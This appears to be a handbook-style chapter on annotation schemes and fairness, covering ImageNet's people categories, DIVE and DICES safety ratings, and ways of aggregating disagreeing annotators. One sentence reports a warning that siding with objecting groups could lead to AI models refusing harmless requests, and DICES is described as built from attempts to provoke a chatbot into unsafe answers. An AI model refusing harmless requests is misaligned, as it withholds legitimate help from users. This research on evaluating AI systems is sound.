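| Merge two classes into a new one | "Working hours" and "contract length" become "terms" | Both change to "terms" |

The handbook suggests merging two classes when annotators and the model both confuse them because they are too similar. The project team should first check that the merged class would still be useful in the finished product, and it has to rewrite the guidelines to match.

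There is only one way to convert each old class, so a short program can update all the earlier labels. Most other changes to guidelines require annotators to correct their old work. The conversion doesn't work in reverse, because a phrase labelled "terms" could have been either of the two old classes. A project that keeps its original labels can undo the change for old batches, but not for batches that annotators labelled with the new classes.

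Converted labels may also differ from what annotators would have chosen if they had started with the new classes. The layout experiments with hate speech and offensive language showed that people's answers depend on which options they see together. Someone who can choose only "education" might apply it to a short course that they would not have labelled a certificate.

### What happened in the job-advertisement project

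Stollenwerk and colleagues list the ten final classes, which include job titles, hard skills, soft skills and employer benefits. They do not say which of the original 16 they dropped or merged, or how this affected agreement and model performance. They refer to a 2021 thesis by Anna Nyqvist, one of the team, for those details.

They do report the final model's performance. Trained on 200 advertisements and tested on 30 others, it had an overall F1 score of 0.72, with class scores ranging from 0.90 for job titles to 0.48 for job tasks. The score for job tasks was low largely because a phrase counted as correct only if the model got every word right. Counted word by word, that score was 0.74. The model usually found the description of a task but got its start or end wrong, and merging job tasks with another class would not have fixed that.

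Scores from before and after the changes would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on each of five classes and 0.3 on a sixth, an average of about 0.72. Dropping the sixth class raises the average to 0.8 even if the model hasn't improved. Scores could also change because the annotators discussed their disagreements and gained experience between batches. They also corrected the latest model's suggestions instead of starting from a blank text, and two people who accept the same suggestion agree whether or not it is right.

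The project did not measure discrimination. All three signs concern consistency and learnability, so a class can show all of them and still be worth keeping. Suppose annotators had a class for demands for perfect Swedish but had trouble distinguishing these from other skills. Merging that class into "hard skills" might help the model, but nobody could then use the results to find employers who demand perfect Swedish for jobs that don't require it.

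### Annotators who simplified the scale

In the Swedish project, the annotators' discussions were one source of evidence about the classes. For the University of California San Diego dissertation *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) gave annotators a more direct role in revising the labels. Their task was to identify ableist language towards autistic people, meaning language that expresses prejudice against them as disabled people.

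The annotators worked in several rounds. In the fourth, they used three methods independently of each other:

- They placed each sentence on a fixed scale.
- They answered a series of questions about each sentence, and an algorithm turned the answers into a score without showing them how.
- They compared sentences with one another.

They then repeated all three activities together in what Rizvi calls a co-design session. The annotators started with the labels from the fourth round and simplified them further, so discussion changed the scheme as well as individual labels. A designer can see from low agreement that something is wrong with a scale, but the people who have used it can better explain which distinctions they cannot make.

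Annotators for AUTALIC, a dataset of Reddit sentences that the dissertation also describes, received an orientation on anti-autistic ableism and a glossary of specialised terms, but they still disagreed strongly about some sentences. This is partly because a sentence can be unclear on its own. In one example, only the surrounding sentences show that the writer is referring to the debunked claim that vaccines cause autism. Having fewer classes would not help an annotator who cannot see those sentences.

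Rizvi also measured self-agreement, or how consistently the same person labels the same item, and takes the results of a preliminary study as a sign of how hard the task is. Self-agreement limits what a simpler scheme can achieve. Suppose an annotator gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. If they label a sentence twice, the two labels match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two people with identical views and the same 90% consistency would also agree only 82% of the time, even though they have no difference of opinion to discuss.

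To compare schemes with different numbers of levels, Rizvi first converted every score to "ableist" or "not ableist". Merging levels can raise raw agreement even when no annotator changes their mind. Suppose two annotators agree on 75 of 100 sentences when there are three levels, and both consider another 15 ableist but differ on how severe they are. With two levels, their agreement rises to 90%. If a scheme still has higher agreement after both sets of labels are converted to the same two classes, the merging cannot be the reason.

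The two-class comparison is the simplest scale for annotators, but it leaves out severity, which may matter to the autistic people the language is about. A moderator with a long queue of posts would want to deal with the worst ones first.

### How ImageNet got its people categories

In both of these projects, the people who designed the classes could revise them as they went along. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million images that became a standard resource for training vision models. Its classes came from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began to build in 1985. The ImageNet team searched the web for pictures of WordNet's nouns and had crowd workers confirm which pictures matched.

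The resulting 21,841 classes included 2,832 kinds of people. Some were occupations, but others were slurs or judgements of character. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen describe how a photograph of a child in sunglasses was put in a class for failures and losers, and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labelled "snob". An awareness measure probably could not have prevented this, because someone who has to decide which photographs show a snob has little to go on except stereotypes.

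Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, and Trevor Paglen, an artist, trained a model on only the people categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded photographs of themselves and saw which category the model assigned them. The site spread widely in September 2019. Ruiz (2019) reported in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* that white users often got absurd job descriptions, while people of colour said they got racist slurs. One Black user wrote that the model returned only racial terms, whatever picture he uploaded.

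That same month, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove more than half of the people categories. The revision had started before the art project, although Ruiz's headline presents the removal as following it. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), who carried out the revision, report that they began work in September 2018 and disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. The public attention may have influenced when they announced the removal.

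### Offensive, sensitive or impossible to picture

In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang and colleagues explain how they filtered the categories in two steps. First, 12 graduate students from four countries judged the names and definitions without considering any pictures. They had three options:

- "Offensive" was for terms that are offensive in any context, such as racial slurs.
- "Sensitive" was for terms that can offend if someone applies them inappropriately. These included categories based on race, religion or sexual orientation, and unflattering ones such as "thief".
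- "Safe" was for everything else.

The instructions suggested that the students ask themselves whether they would like the label applied to them, and told them to choose the stricter option when in doubt. They also had to read each definition carefully, because a word like "lightweight" was safe when it meant a wrestler but not when it meant an insignificant person. The students found 438 offensive and 1,155 sensitive categories, and the team decided to remove both kinds.

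The second step dealt with categories that are harmless but hard to recognise in a photograph. Crowd workers rated how easily they could form a mental image of each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on 20 obvious cases and averaged the rest. Categories that averaged below 4 failed, such as "job candidate" at 2.64, while "cashier" passed with 4.20.

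| Stage | People categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing offensive and sensitive categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After removing categories that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The second test alone would have removed most of the sensitive categories. In an earlier analysis, Yang and colleagues had crowd workers rate both the sensitive and the safe categories, and only 219 of the 2,394 categories scored above 4. Since 158 safe categories passed, only about 60 of the 1,155 sensitive ones can have passed. The students' more debatable judgements therefore affected the final list less than you would expect from the first step.

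### Classes that pass every test

A category can be easy to imagine but impossible to recognise in a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, probably because many people can picture their own, but nothing in an image shows that a woman is somebody's daughter. Workers gave low ratings to words they didn't know. "Cotter", a word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, compared with 3.36 for "peasant". Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they used this measure because psychologists had an established way to collect it.

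They also checked whether these categories are easier for a vision model to learn. A network trained on 143 of the safe categories was right 63.8% of the time for the ones that were easy to picture and 53.0% for the others. The relationship was weak (r = 0.23), and there were exceptions. The model recognised "bridegroom" only 40% of the time, mainly because WordNet has two nearly identical categories with that name. The job-advertisement team would probably have merged the two categories.

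"Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, had the opposite problem. The crowd workers who built the dataset had accepted many pictures of old artefacts, some with no people in them. These pictures looked so distinctive that the model was right 89% of the time. Because the annotators had agreed and the model was accurate, at least two of the three signs from the Swedish project would not have revealed the problem.

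Stereotypes can go unnoticed in the same way. Pictures in the category "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines had returned the most distinctive pictures, and annotators had agreed only on those. Low agreement and poor model performance can reveal a confusing class, but a class built on a stereotype may have neither, so someone has to ask whether the class makes sense for the data.

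### What the revision left behind

The revised dataset came out in 2021. ImageNet (2021) reports removing 2,702 categories. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024), which examined what remained, shows the total falling from 21,841 to 19,167. That is a difference of 2,674, which matches the 158 person categories that were kept.

They found categories that overlap, such as "professor" and "assistant professor", and others that depend on a relationship, such as "stranger". The "rapper" category contained only Black men. Removing a category did not always remove its images, because many had more than one label. The revised dataset still contained 25,593 images from the deleted categories under other labels, including some from "cover girl" that remained under "G-string".

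Removing a class from a published dataset does little if developers already have the old files, and the old version of ImageNet also stayed in use. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models from a popular online library, all trained on the full ImageNet or a variant of it. Only one used the revised dataset, although 20 dated from after the revision. Most of the others relied on the 2011 version or on companies' own copies, which still had the problematic categories.

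Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the removal in 2019 but doubted that technical fixes would solve the deeper problem. They argue that assumptions enter a dataset through the general idea behind its classes, through each class and through each labelled picture. A dataset that sorts faces by emotion, for example, assumes that a face reliably shows what a person feels. Luccioni and Crawford go further and object to assigning people an identity from a photograph at all. A woman holding a child may not be a mother, and a person playing the piano may not be a rock star.

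This objection is convincing for "stranger" and "daughter" but weaker for "swimmer". Yang and colleagues point out that a pool operator might want software to find swimmers for safety reasons, and that each use needs its own ethical assessment. Such software has to detect what someone is doing, which a photograph can show. Yang and colleagues also wonder whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball".

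### Google and Microsoft drop labels

In February 2020, Google also removed labels from a finished product. Cloud Vision, a service that developers use to tag images, began labelling people "person" instead of "man" or "woman", as The Next Web reported in *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). Google told VentureBeat that a person's gender cannot be inferred from their appearance and that the labels conflicted with its principle of avoiding unfair bias.

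This is the same operation as merging two classes in the job-advertisement project. It rules out one kind of error, since a service that labels everyone "person" can't label a woman as a man. It doesn't prevent other errors, so if the model fails to detect people with dark skin more often than others, it will still do so after the change.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop estimating people's emotions, gender, age, smile, hair, facial hair and makeup. New customers lost access to these features immediately, and existing ones kept it until 30 June 2023. The company said experts do not agree on what emotions are, and that the link between expressions and feelings does not hold across regions and demographic groups. It also worried that customers could use the estimates to stereotype people or deny them services.

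Microsoft made an exception for accessibility, keeping the technology for products such as Seeing AI, which describes objects for people with visual impairments (Fortune, 2022). The company evidently thought the risk depended on the use, and it narrowed the uses instead of deleting the capability. The decision appears to stand, as Microsoft's list of changes to the Face service, with entries up to March 2026, still describes these features as retired and doesn't mention their return.

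Neither company published a measurement of how much discrimination its decision prevented. The case for the decisions is that the labels were invalid or easy to misuse, which a better annotator pool or clearer guidelines would not have fixed. If a face doesn't reveal what someone feels, a model trained on more consistent "angry" labels would still misjudge who is angry.

### Losing the means to check

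Labels that are risky in a product can be necessary for testing it. In the CV example, an auditor who doesn't know which applicants have foreign surnames can see that the software accepted 90 of 200 people, but not that it accepted 50 from one group and 40 from the other.

The ImageNet team faced this conflict with its own data. For each of 139 surviving categories, crowd workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 100 pictures. On average, only 6.2% of the pictures in a category had the label for dark skin. Publishing the labels would have let other researchers test whether their models work equally well for everyone. But Yang and colleagues withheld them because some were bound to be wrong, and a wrong label could distress the person in the picture.

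They proposed a website that would use the labels without revealing them. A researcher could request a category with equal numbers of men and women, for example, and the site would leave out pictures of the larger group. It would also hold back a tenth of the smaller group's pictures, so that nobody could infer a person's recorded gender from a missing picture. If the category had 70 pictures of men and 30 of women, the researcher would receive 27 of each, or 54 of the original 100.

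A balanced set of pictures can help with training, but Yang and colleagues concede that nobody outside the team could calculate a model's error rate for each group. Meta, by contrast, included labels for apparent gender in FACET, which made it possible to find a gap in how well a model recognised dancers of different apparent genders.

A project can limit who has access to these labels instead of removing them entirely. Microsoft removed gender from what its customers could request, but in the same announcement it described collecting data to find differences in performance between demographic groups. It also offered customers tools for testing fairness on their own data, although they would need another source for the group labels. The CV project could similarly hide surnames from the annotators and the model, then let an auditor compare the results by surname.

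### Merging "offensive" with "hate speech"

Merging can also make an existing bias more harmful. The first dataset in the dialect study had separate classes for offensive language and hate speech, which annotators often find hard to tell apart. A project that followed the Swedish procedure might well merge them. Agreement would rise, and the model would no longer confuse the two.

But the dialect errors were mostly in the "offensive" class. Suppose a platform hides offensive posts and suspends people for hate speech. At the error rates in that study, it would hide about 46 of every 100 harmless tweets in AAE and 9 of every 100 in white-aligned English. If the project merged both classes under the name "hate speech", the same errors would lead to suspensions. The difference would still be 37 tweets per 100, so a fairness check that only counted errors would show no change.

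The project could instead drop the "offensive" class and treat those tweets as acceptable. Most of the dialect errors would disappear, at least in this dataset, because they would no longer have any consequences. But the platform would also leave up genuinely offensive posts, including ones aimed at African Americans. Both options reduce three classes to two and could raise agreement by a similar amount, but they have opposite effects on AAE speakers. Before merging classes, a project should check which groups each class's errors affect and what will happen to people whose posts end up in the new class.

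## What a diverse annotator pool catches: image safety ratings in 2025

The handbook recommends a varied annotator pool because a project can only check whom an error harms if someone notices the error. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) examined this idea at Google in *Whose View of Safety?*. They built DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images, each with its prompt, the text a user had typed to get it. People from 30 demographic groups rated how harmful the images were.

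### 1,000 images and 637 annotators

The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce harmful pictures. The person who submitted each image had judged it unsafe, and five annotators trained in safety policy had then given their own judgments. Rastogi and colleagues chose 450 images for possible bias, 300 for sexually explicit content and 250 for violence. Prompts in the bias category included "Mexican men" and "a group of smart mathematics students". Within each topic, the researchers preferred images on which the six earlier judgments were split.

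The team recruited the new annotators through Prolific, and all lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The team combined two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups (white, Black, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian) into 30 groups and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After the team excluded careless annotators, 637 remained. The ethnic groups were broad: "South Asian" included Southeast Asian annotators, and "East Asian" included Middle Eastern ones.

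Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". They rated each image twice, once for how harmful they found it and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, this is descriptive annotation. Every image received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a measure similar to kappa.

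### Five ratings from each side

Safety evaluations often collect only three to five ratings per item, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated what pools of that size would conclude. For South Asian annotators, for example, the simulation worked as follows:

1. Divide the annotators into South Asian annotators and everyone else.
2. For each image, draw five ratings at random from each side and average them. If the South Asian average is above a threshold and the other average is not, put the image on a list.
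3. Repeat the draw 100 times and keep the images that made the list in at least half of the repetitions.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4 and the threshold is 2. If the five South Asian ratings are 3, 3, 2, 4 and 1, their average of 2.6 is above the threshold. If the other five are 0, 1, 3, 1 and 0, their average of 1.0 is below it, so the image goes on the list for that repetition.

Of the 450 bias images, South Asian, Latinx and Black annotators each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that everyone else passed. White annotators passed 17 bias images that the others flagged. In each category, women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. Gen Z annotators (aged 18 to 27) caught more bias than older ones, but age made little difference for explicit or violent images.

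The figure of 17 images, about 4% of the bias category, is the relevant one for a team that wants to know what an all-white pool would miss. The larger figures are for a pool that excludes only one ethnic group.

### How much could be chance

Each image had about 32 ratings, so only about six came from each ethnic group. Drawing five of those six ratings 100 times produces nearly the same sample each time, so the repetitions do little to show whether six other South Asian annotators would also have objected.

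Luck could account for many of the 24 to 28 images. Suppose ethnicity makes no difference, and 30% of people in every group would call a certain image unsafe. By chance, at least four of the six people from one group would do so about 7% of the time. If all 450 bias images were like this, each ethnic group would appear to catch about 32 images that the rest of the pool passed. If only 20% of people objected to each image, the number would be about 8. These figures are only a rough guide, because the real simulation averaged scores instead of counting votes.

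Chance doesn't explain the whole pattern, because it would affect white annotators the same way, and their results went in the opposite direction. The groups apparently differ, but any particular image may be on a group's list by chance. The comparison between men and women is more reliable, since men and women each gave about 16 ratings per image.

### Small differences on average

Rastogi and colleagues also calculated how likely a random member of one group was to give a higher harm score than a random member of another. A probability of 0.5 means no difference.

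| Comparison | Harm to the annotator | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black annotators higher than white annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z higher than Gen X (aged 44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, but with almost 32,000 responses, even a tiny difference can be significant. The gaps were smaller when annotators judged harm to others, perhaps because people who react differently themselves can still make similar guesses about what offends someone else.

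Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Black Gen Z annotators were the most cohesive group compared with outsiders, but agreement among them was only 0.33. East Asian Gen X annotators agreed less with each other than with people outside their group. One annotator therefore cannot represent a whole group.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed DIVE and seven other datasets. In DIVE, gender, age and ethnicity together accounted for only about 9% of the variation in how strict annotators generally were. Most of the variation was between individuals within the same groups.

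A group could still notice particular problems. Suppose Latinx annotators are exactly as strict as everyone else on 430 images but recognise an insulting stereotype in the other 20. Their average would hardly change, but a pool without them would miss all 20. The simulation tests for such cases directly, so it is more relevant to the handbook's advice than the averages are, despite its problem with small samples.

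### Whether the objection is right

Like the dialect experiment, DIVE has no independent standard, so a flag shows that people objected to an image, not that they were right.

Saakyan and colleagues treat objections from one part of the world as problems that annotators elsewhere would miss. They used an international survey to divide annotators into four groups by the values common in their countries, which range from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. An item counted as culturally sensitive if exactly one of the four groups would probably call it unsafe. In DIVE, 123 of the 887 images with enough ratings (13.9%) met this definition. The share was roughly 10% in most of the datasets, but fell to about 3% overall under a stricter threshold.

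The standard for DIVE was easy to meet. Any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as unsafe, and a group needed only three ratings of an image to be included. If two of the three were unsafe, the formula gives a 69% probability that most people in that group would rate the image unsafe, which is enough to meet the standard if the other groups clearly consider it safe.

Two examples from the other datasets show why objections need a closer look. The first is a post complaining about the Roman Catholic Church. All five annotators from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. The second is a post congratulating Uganda on fighting "violent homosexuality". Of the 15 annotators from secular, self-expressive countries, 11 called it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries focused on survival.

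A project that always sided with the group that objects would remove both posts. Many people would accept removing the second post but see removing the first as censorship of legitimate criticism. Saakyan and colleagues warn that such a rule could lead to censorship and to AI models that refuse harmless requests.

### Trained annotators and automatic classifiers

Rastogi and colleagues compared DIVE's annotators with the five policy annotators and with two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. By majority vote, the policy annotators called 24% of the images unsafe. LlavaGuard flagged 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. The table shows where all three gave the same verdict:

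| Category | Images | All three said safe | All three said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

The team gave each image one verdict by taking the higher of each DIVE annotator's two harm scores, then the most common of those scores. Measured against these verdicts, the policy annotators and both classifiers missed the most in the bias category. The policy annotators and LlavaGuard missed fewer explicit and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on explicit ones.

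*ModelCitizens* (2025) reports a similar problem with text. Its annotators included both members of the groups the texts were about and outsiders. Measured against their labels, three widely used moderation tools had high false negative rates, meaning the tools passed many harmful texts.

However, the team's choice of images makes the policy annotators look worse than they were. In the original collection, a majority of them had called about 53% of the images unsafe. In DIVE the share was 24%, because the team preferred images with divided verdicts and included few that everyone had considered unsafe. For 37% of DIVE's images, the submitter was the only one of the six people who had said "unsafe". The selection therefore favoured images that the policy annotators had passed but another person found harmful. The team did not use the classifiers to select images, although such images may also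 be harder than average for them to classify.

The two groups also had different tasks. The policy annotators applied safety guidelines, while DIVE's annotators gave their own opinions and guessed at other people's. Using the higher of these two scores made DIVE's ratings stricter, because someone who found an image harmless but thought it might upset others counted as having objected.

The team also did not know the policy annotators' gender, age or ethnicity, and acknowledges that it could not separate the effects of training from those of background. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), a forerunner of the DIVE paper, found that Gen Z and Millennial annotators disagreed with experts about bias more than Gen X annotators did. This could mean the experts were older, or that their guidelines reflected an older idea of bias.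 A fairer test would give a diverse pool and a uniform one the same guidelines and training, and compare what each missed.

### Chatbot conversations: the opposite result

In DICES, DIVE's predecessor, a diverse pool raised fewer objections than the experts did. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. One part contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from annotators in India and the United States. The other contains 350 conversations, and 123 Americans of different ages and ethnicities rated all of them. The team later excluded 19 of these annotators for careless work.

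Google's safety experts also judged the 350 conversations. In 30% of them, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority of the diverse pool said "safe". The reverse happened in only 4%.

One possible reason is that the experts wrote the guidelines and knew them better. The questions covered topics such as endorsing brands and taking political sides, which many people would not think of as unsafe. Another is that the majority vote hid objections, since a third of all individual ratings were "unsafe" but many of the annotators who gave them were outvoted. The conversations also differ from DIVE's images, which the team selected partly because policy annotators disagreed about them. Neither result therefore shows whether diverse annotators or trained experts notice more in general.

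### What the annotators objected to

In *"Just a strange pic"* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team studied the reasons behind DIVE's ratings. Annotators could explain their answers in comments, and left 5,372. A third of the annotators never commented and 90 wrote more than 20 comments each, so the comments represent some annotators far better than others.

Many comments described problems that diverse recruitment is meant to catch. For one set of portraits, an annotator wrote "All black murderers? Oof." Others objected that a picture of a secretary on a table was sexualised and relied on a stereotype about women.

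Some objections had little to do with bias. Annotators described distorted faces as disturbing, and one took a badly drawn face as a sign of pain. A picture of a sleeping man covered in red paint alarmed people who thought the paint was blood. Annotators also judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to focus on the picture. An obvious problem could draw attention away from another, as when nudity overshadowed a stereotype in the same image. A high harm score may therefore reflect a technical fault, an offensive prompt or a problem other than the one the researchers had in mind.

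Wang and colleagues also tested whether women reacted more strongly because many of the pictures sexualised women, and people of colour because many showed ethnic stereotypes. They measured how far each group's ratings of harm to others exceeded its ratings of harm to itself. This gap was 0.155 points smaller for women than for men, and still 0.140 points smaller without the 350 sexual and gender-related images. It was 0.071 points larger for white annotators than for everyone else, and 0.074 points larger without the 200 images about race and nationality.

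The team concludes that depictions of the annotators' own identities did not drive the differences. The result is good evidence against the idea that people object only when a picture concerns them. But removing images by topic does not remove every picture of a woman or a person of colour. The test also combined all non-white annotators, although a picture of a Black man does not depict an East Asian annotator's identity. Because the test used average scores, it doesn't explain why particular groups flagged the 24 to 28 bias images in the simulation.

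### Unclear rules or different values

When annotators disagree, a project needs to know whether to rewrite its guidelines or decide whose view should count. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues developed a method at Apple for telling which is needed (*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, 2026). It uses the labels annotators have already given, because asking people to explain each decision is expensive and their explanations can be unreliable.

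The method starts with a list of features that a conversation may have, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. For each annotator, an algorithm looks for combinations of features that predict the label "unsafe". If a conversation has none of these combinations, the method predicts "safe". Researchers can compare the resulting short set of rules with another annotator's or with rules derived from the experts' labels.

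When Oesterling and colleagues applied this to the 350 DICES conversations, they found three kinds of disagreement, each with a different remedy:

| Reason | Example from DICES | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Annotators judged the user's harmful message instead of the chatbot's safe reply | Clearer instructions and quality checks |
| Unclear rule | The chatbot changed the subject without rejecting a harmful statement | A rule on whether this is acceptable |
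| Different values | Groups had different priorities when the chatbot dealt with misinformation | A decision about how to include each view |

For the last kind, the team derived rules from the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most Millennials called this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

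This example shows how hard it is to separate the reasons for disagreement. The chatbot changed the subject here too, so the generations may have filled the same gap in the guidelines differently. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the boundary between such reasons is often unclear, and that their method shows who disagrees about what but not why. They also warn against using the group rules to predict what an individual thinks.

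A project can test the distinction by clarifying the rule and having people label the items again. If the difference between the groups disappears, the rule was probably the problem. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a process with a similar aim. Annotators first tried the guidelines on about 50 examples, and the team answered their questions and added missing rules. Five annotators then labelled each item independently. All five labels differed from one another on only about 1% of items, and the paper cites this as evidence that the remaining disagreement did not come from unclear guidelines. But an unclear rule could split annotators three to two, and the 1% figure does not include those items.

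Annotators' values can differ for reasons other than demographics. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreement about the safety of mental health chatbots to their professional frameworks and norms rather than their demographics. A pool balanced by gender, age and ethnicity could still consist of people with the same professional training.

### The odds of noticing a problem

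Even if a diverse pool includes someone who would see a problem in an image, that person may not be assigned the image or may be outvoted. Suppose a tenth of the pool can recognise a particular stereotype. If five randomly chosen annotators judge an image that contains it, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them will recognise the stereotype.

For a majority vote to preserve the flag, at least three of the five must recognise the stereotype. The probability is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.9%. Adding annotators makes these two probabilities move in opposite directions:

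| Annotators per image | At least one sees the problem | A majority sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 52% | 0.3% |
| 21 | 89% | 0.0001% |

Reserving one of the five places for someone who knows the stereotype guarantees that at least one annotator notices it. But a majority also requires at least two of the other four to agree, which happens only 5% of the time. Averaging scores, as the DIVE simulation did, partly accounts for how strongly people object, but one rating of 4 and four ratings of 0 average only 0.8.

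A project that knows what knowledge it needs can recruit annotators who have it. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), which tests AI models in different countries and languages, uses three bilingual annotators per response, all with lived experience of the place. If 80% of such people recognise a problem, a majority of three will flag it 90% of the time. In this case, three well-chosen annotators are more useful than a majority vote of 21 random ones.

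Using different annotators for different images also helps. If the same stereotype appears in 20 images and the same five annotators judge them all, the chance that anyone notices it is still 41%. If five new people judge each image, someone will almost certainly notice it at least once. In the CV project, a mistake in the guidelines would probably affect many applications, so one good objection could be enough to correct the rule for all of them, provided the project reads objections before the vote removes them.

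### Alternatives to a majority vote

The simplest alternative is to flag an item if anyone objects, but this also keeps every mistaken objection. If each annotator wrongly flags 5% of harmless items, five annotators will together flag 23% of them, and 20 annotators will flag 64%. A project can avoid this by treating a single objection as a reason to discuss the item rather than as a final label. The group discussion in Stollenwerk's handbook does this, provided people feel able to disagree with the majority.

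Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that diverse recruitment is not enough if projects then average the labels. They point out that researchers often confuse statistical bias, meaning labels far from the average, with social bias, meaning prejudice against a group. Someone who knows a community well may give labels far from the average because the average itself is prejudiced. A quality check that removes unusual annotators could therefore remove the person the project most needs.

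A project can keep the proportion of annotators who chose each class instead of a single label. If two of five say "unsafe", the model learns to predict 40% "unsafe" rather than simply "safe", and the developer can decide how large a minority should trigger a warning. The proportion doesn't show whether those two annotators had a good reason or were careless. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including some items so clear that no reasonable person would disagree, to identify careless annotators without removing dissent.

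Another option is to model each annotator separately. A model learns from the labels each person has given and predicts how that person would label a new item. Developers can then see who would object and choose how to combine the predictions.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes this choice an explicit step. A developer decides who should sit on a jury. To judge tweets in AAE, for example, the developer could give half of the seats to Black annotators, even if they make up only a tenth of the pool. The system then fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators from the dataset who have the required characteristics, and predicts how each would label the tweet. It repeats this with many juries, averages the predictions within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

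In an ordinary majority vote, the make-up of the annotator pool decides how much influence each group has. With this procedure, the developer decides that by choosing the composition of the jury, and has to justify the choice. The procedure still averages the jurors' views, so a view that only one juror in twelve holds has little effect. Predictions may also be poor for groups with few annotators in the dataset, and demographic information doesn't always improve them. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier system that performed better than models using only the text, but gained nothing from the annotators' demographics.

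Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority. In DICES, most demographic groups had rules that identified conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority did not, and adding these rules would preserve such objections. But the added rules can only label more conversations unsafe, so they cannot help a group whose harmless speech the majority condemns. They could make the problem worse for AAE speakers, whose tweets annotators already flagged too often.

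All of these methods are hard to evaluate, because most researchers still test their models against majority labels, as Fleisig and colleagues point out. If a tenth of annotators recognise a stereotype and the model learns to flag it, the flag counts as an error, as in the CV example.

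## Recruiting by identity: when it changes the labels and when it does not

A project recruiting a diverse annotator pool has to decide which differences between people matter for its task. If annotators mistake AAE for abuse, for example, the project might recruit more Black annotators. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Maarten Sap, who also led the 2019 dialect experiment, and five colleagues tested whether Black and white annotators judge AAE posts differently. They found no significant difference, but annotators' politics and beliefs about race were associated with their ratings.

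### Race, politics and beliefs about race

The team ran two studies in the United States. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts: five in AAE, five with anti-Black content and five with swearwords. The second imitated an ordinary labelling project, with 571 posts divided among 173 people. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Participants in both studies said how offensive and how racist they found the posts, and answered questions about their attitudes. The scale for racist beliefs measured resentment towards minorities and denial of racial inequality.

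The table shows correlations from the first study. A negative number means that people with more of the characteristic gave lower ratings.

| Characteristic | Anti-Black posts: offensive | Anti-Black posts: racist | AAE posts: racist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 | Not significant |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 | Not significant |
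| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |

People with stronger racist beliefs tended to find anti-Black posts much less offensive and AAE posts slightly more racist. Racist beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% of the variation in how racist they found the AAE posts (a correlation of 0.09).

Black and white annotators differed by only 0.14 standard deviations in how offensive they found the AAE posts. But only about 80 participants were Black, so the margin of error is about ±0.23 and the true difference could be moderate. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts significantly more offensive than white annotators did, averaging 3.85 out of 5 against 3.59 (d = 0.30). The first study also used only AAE posts without swearwords or slurs, which excluded expressions like "his ass" that outsiders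 most easily misread.

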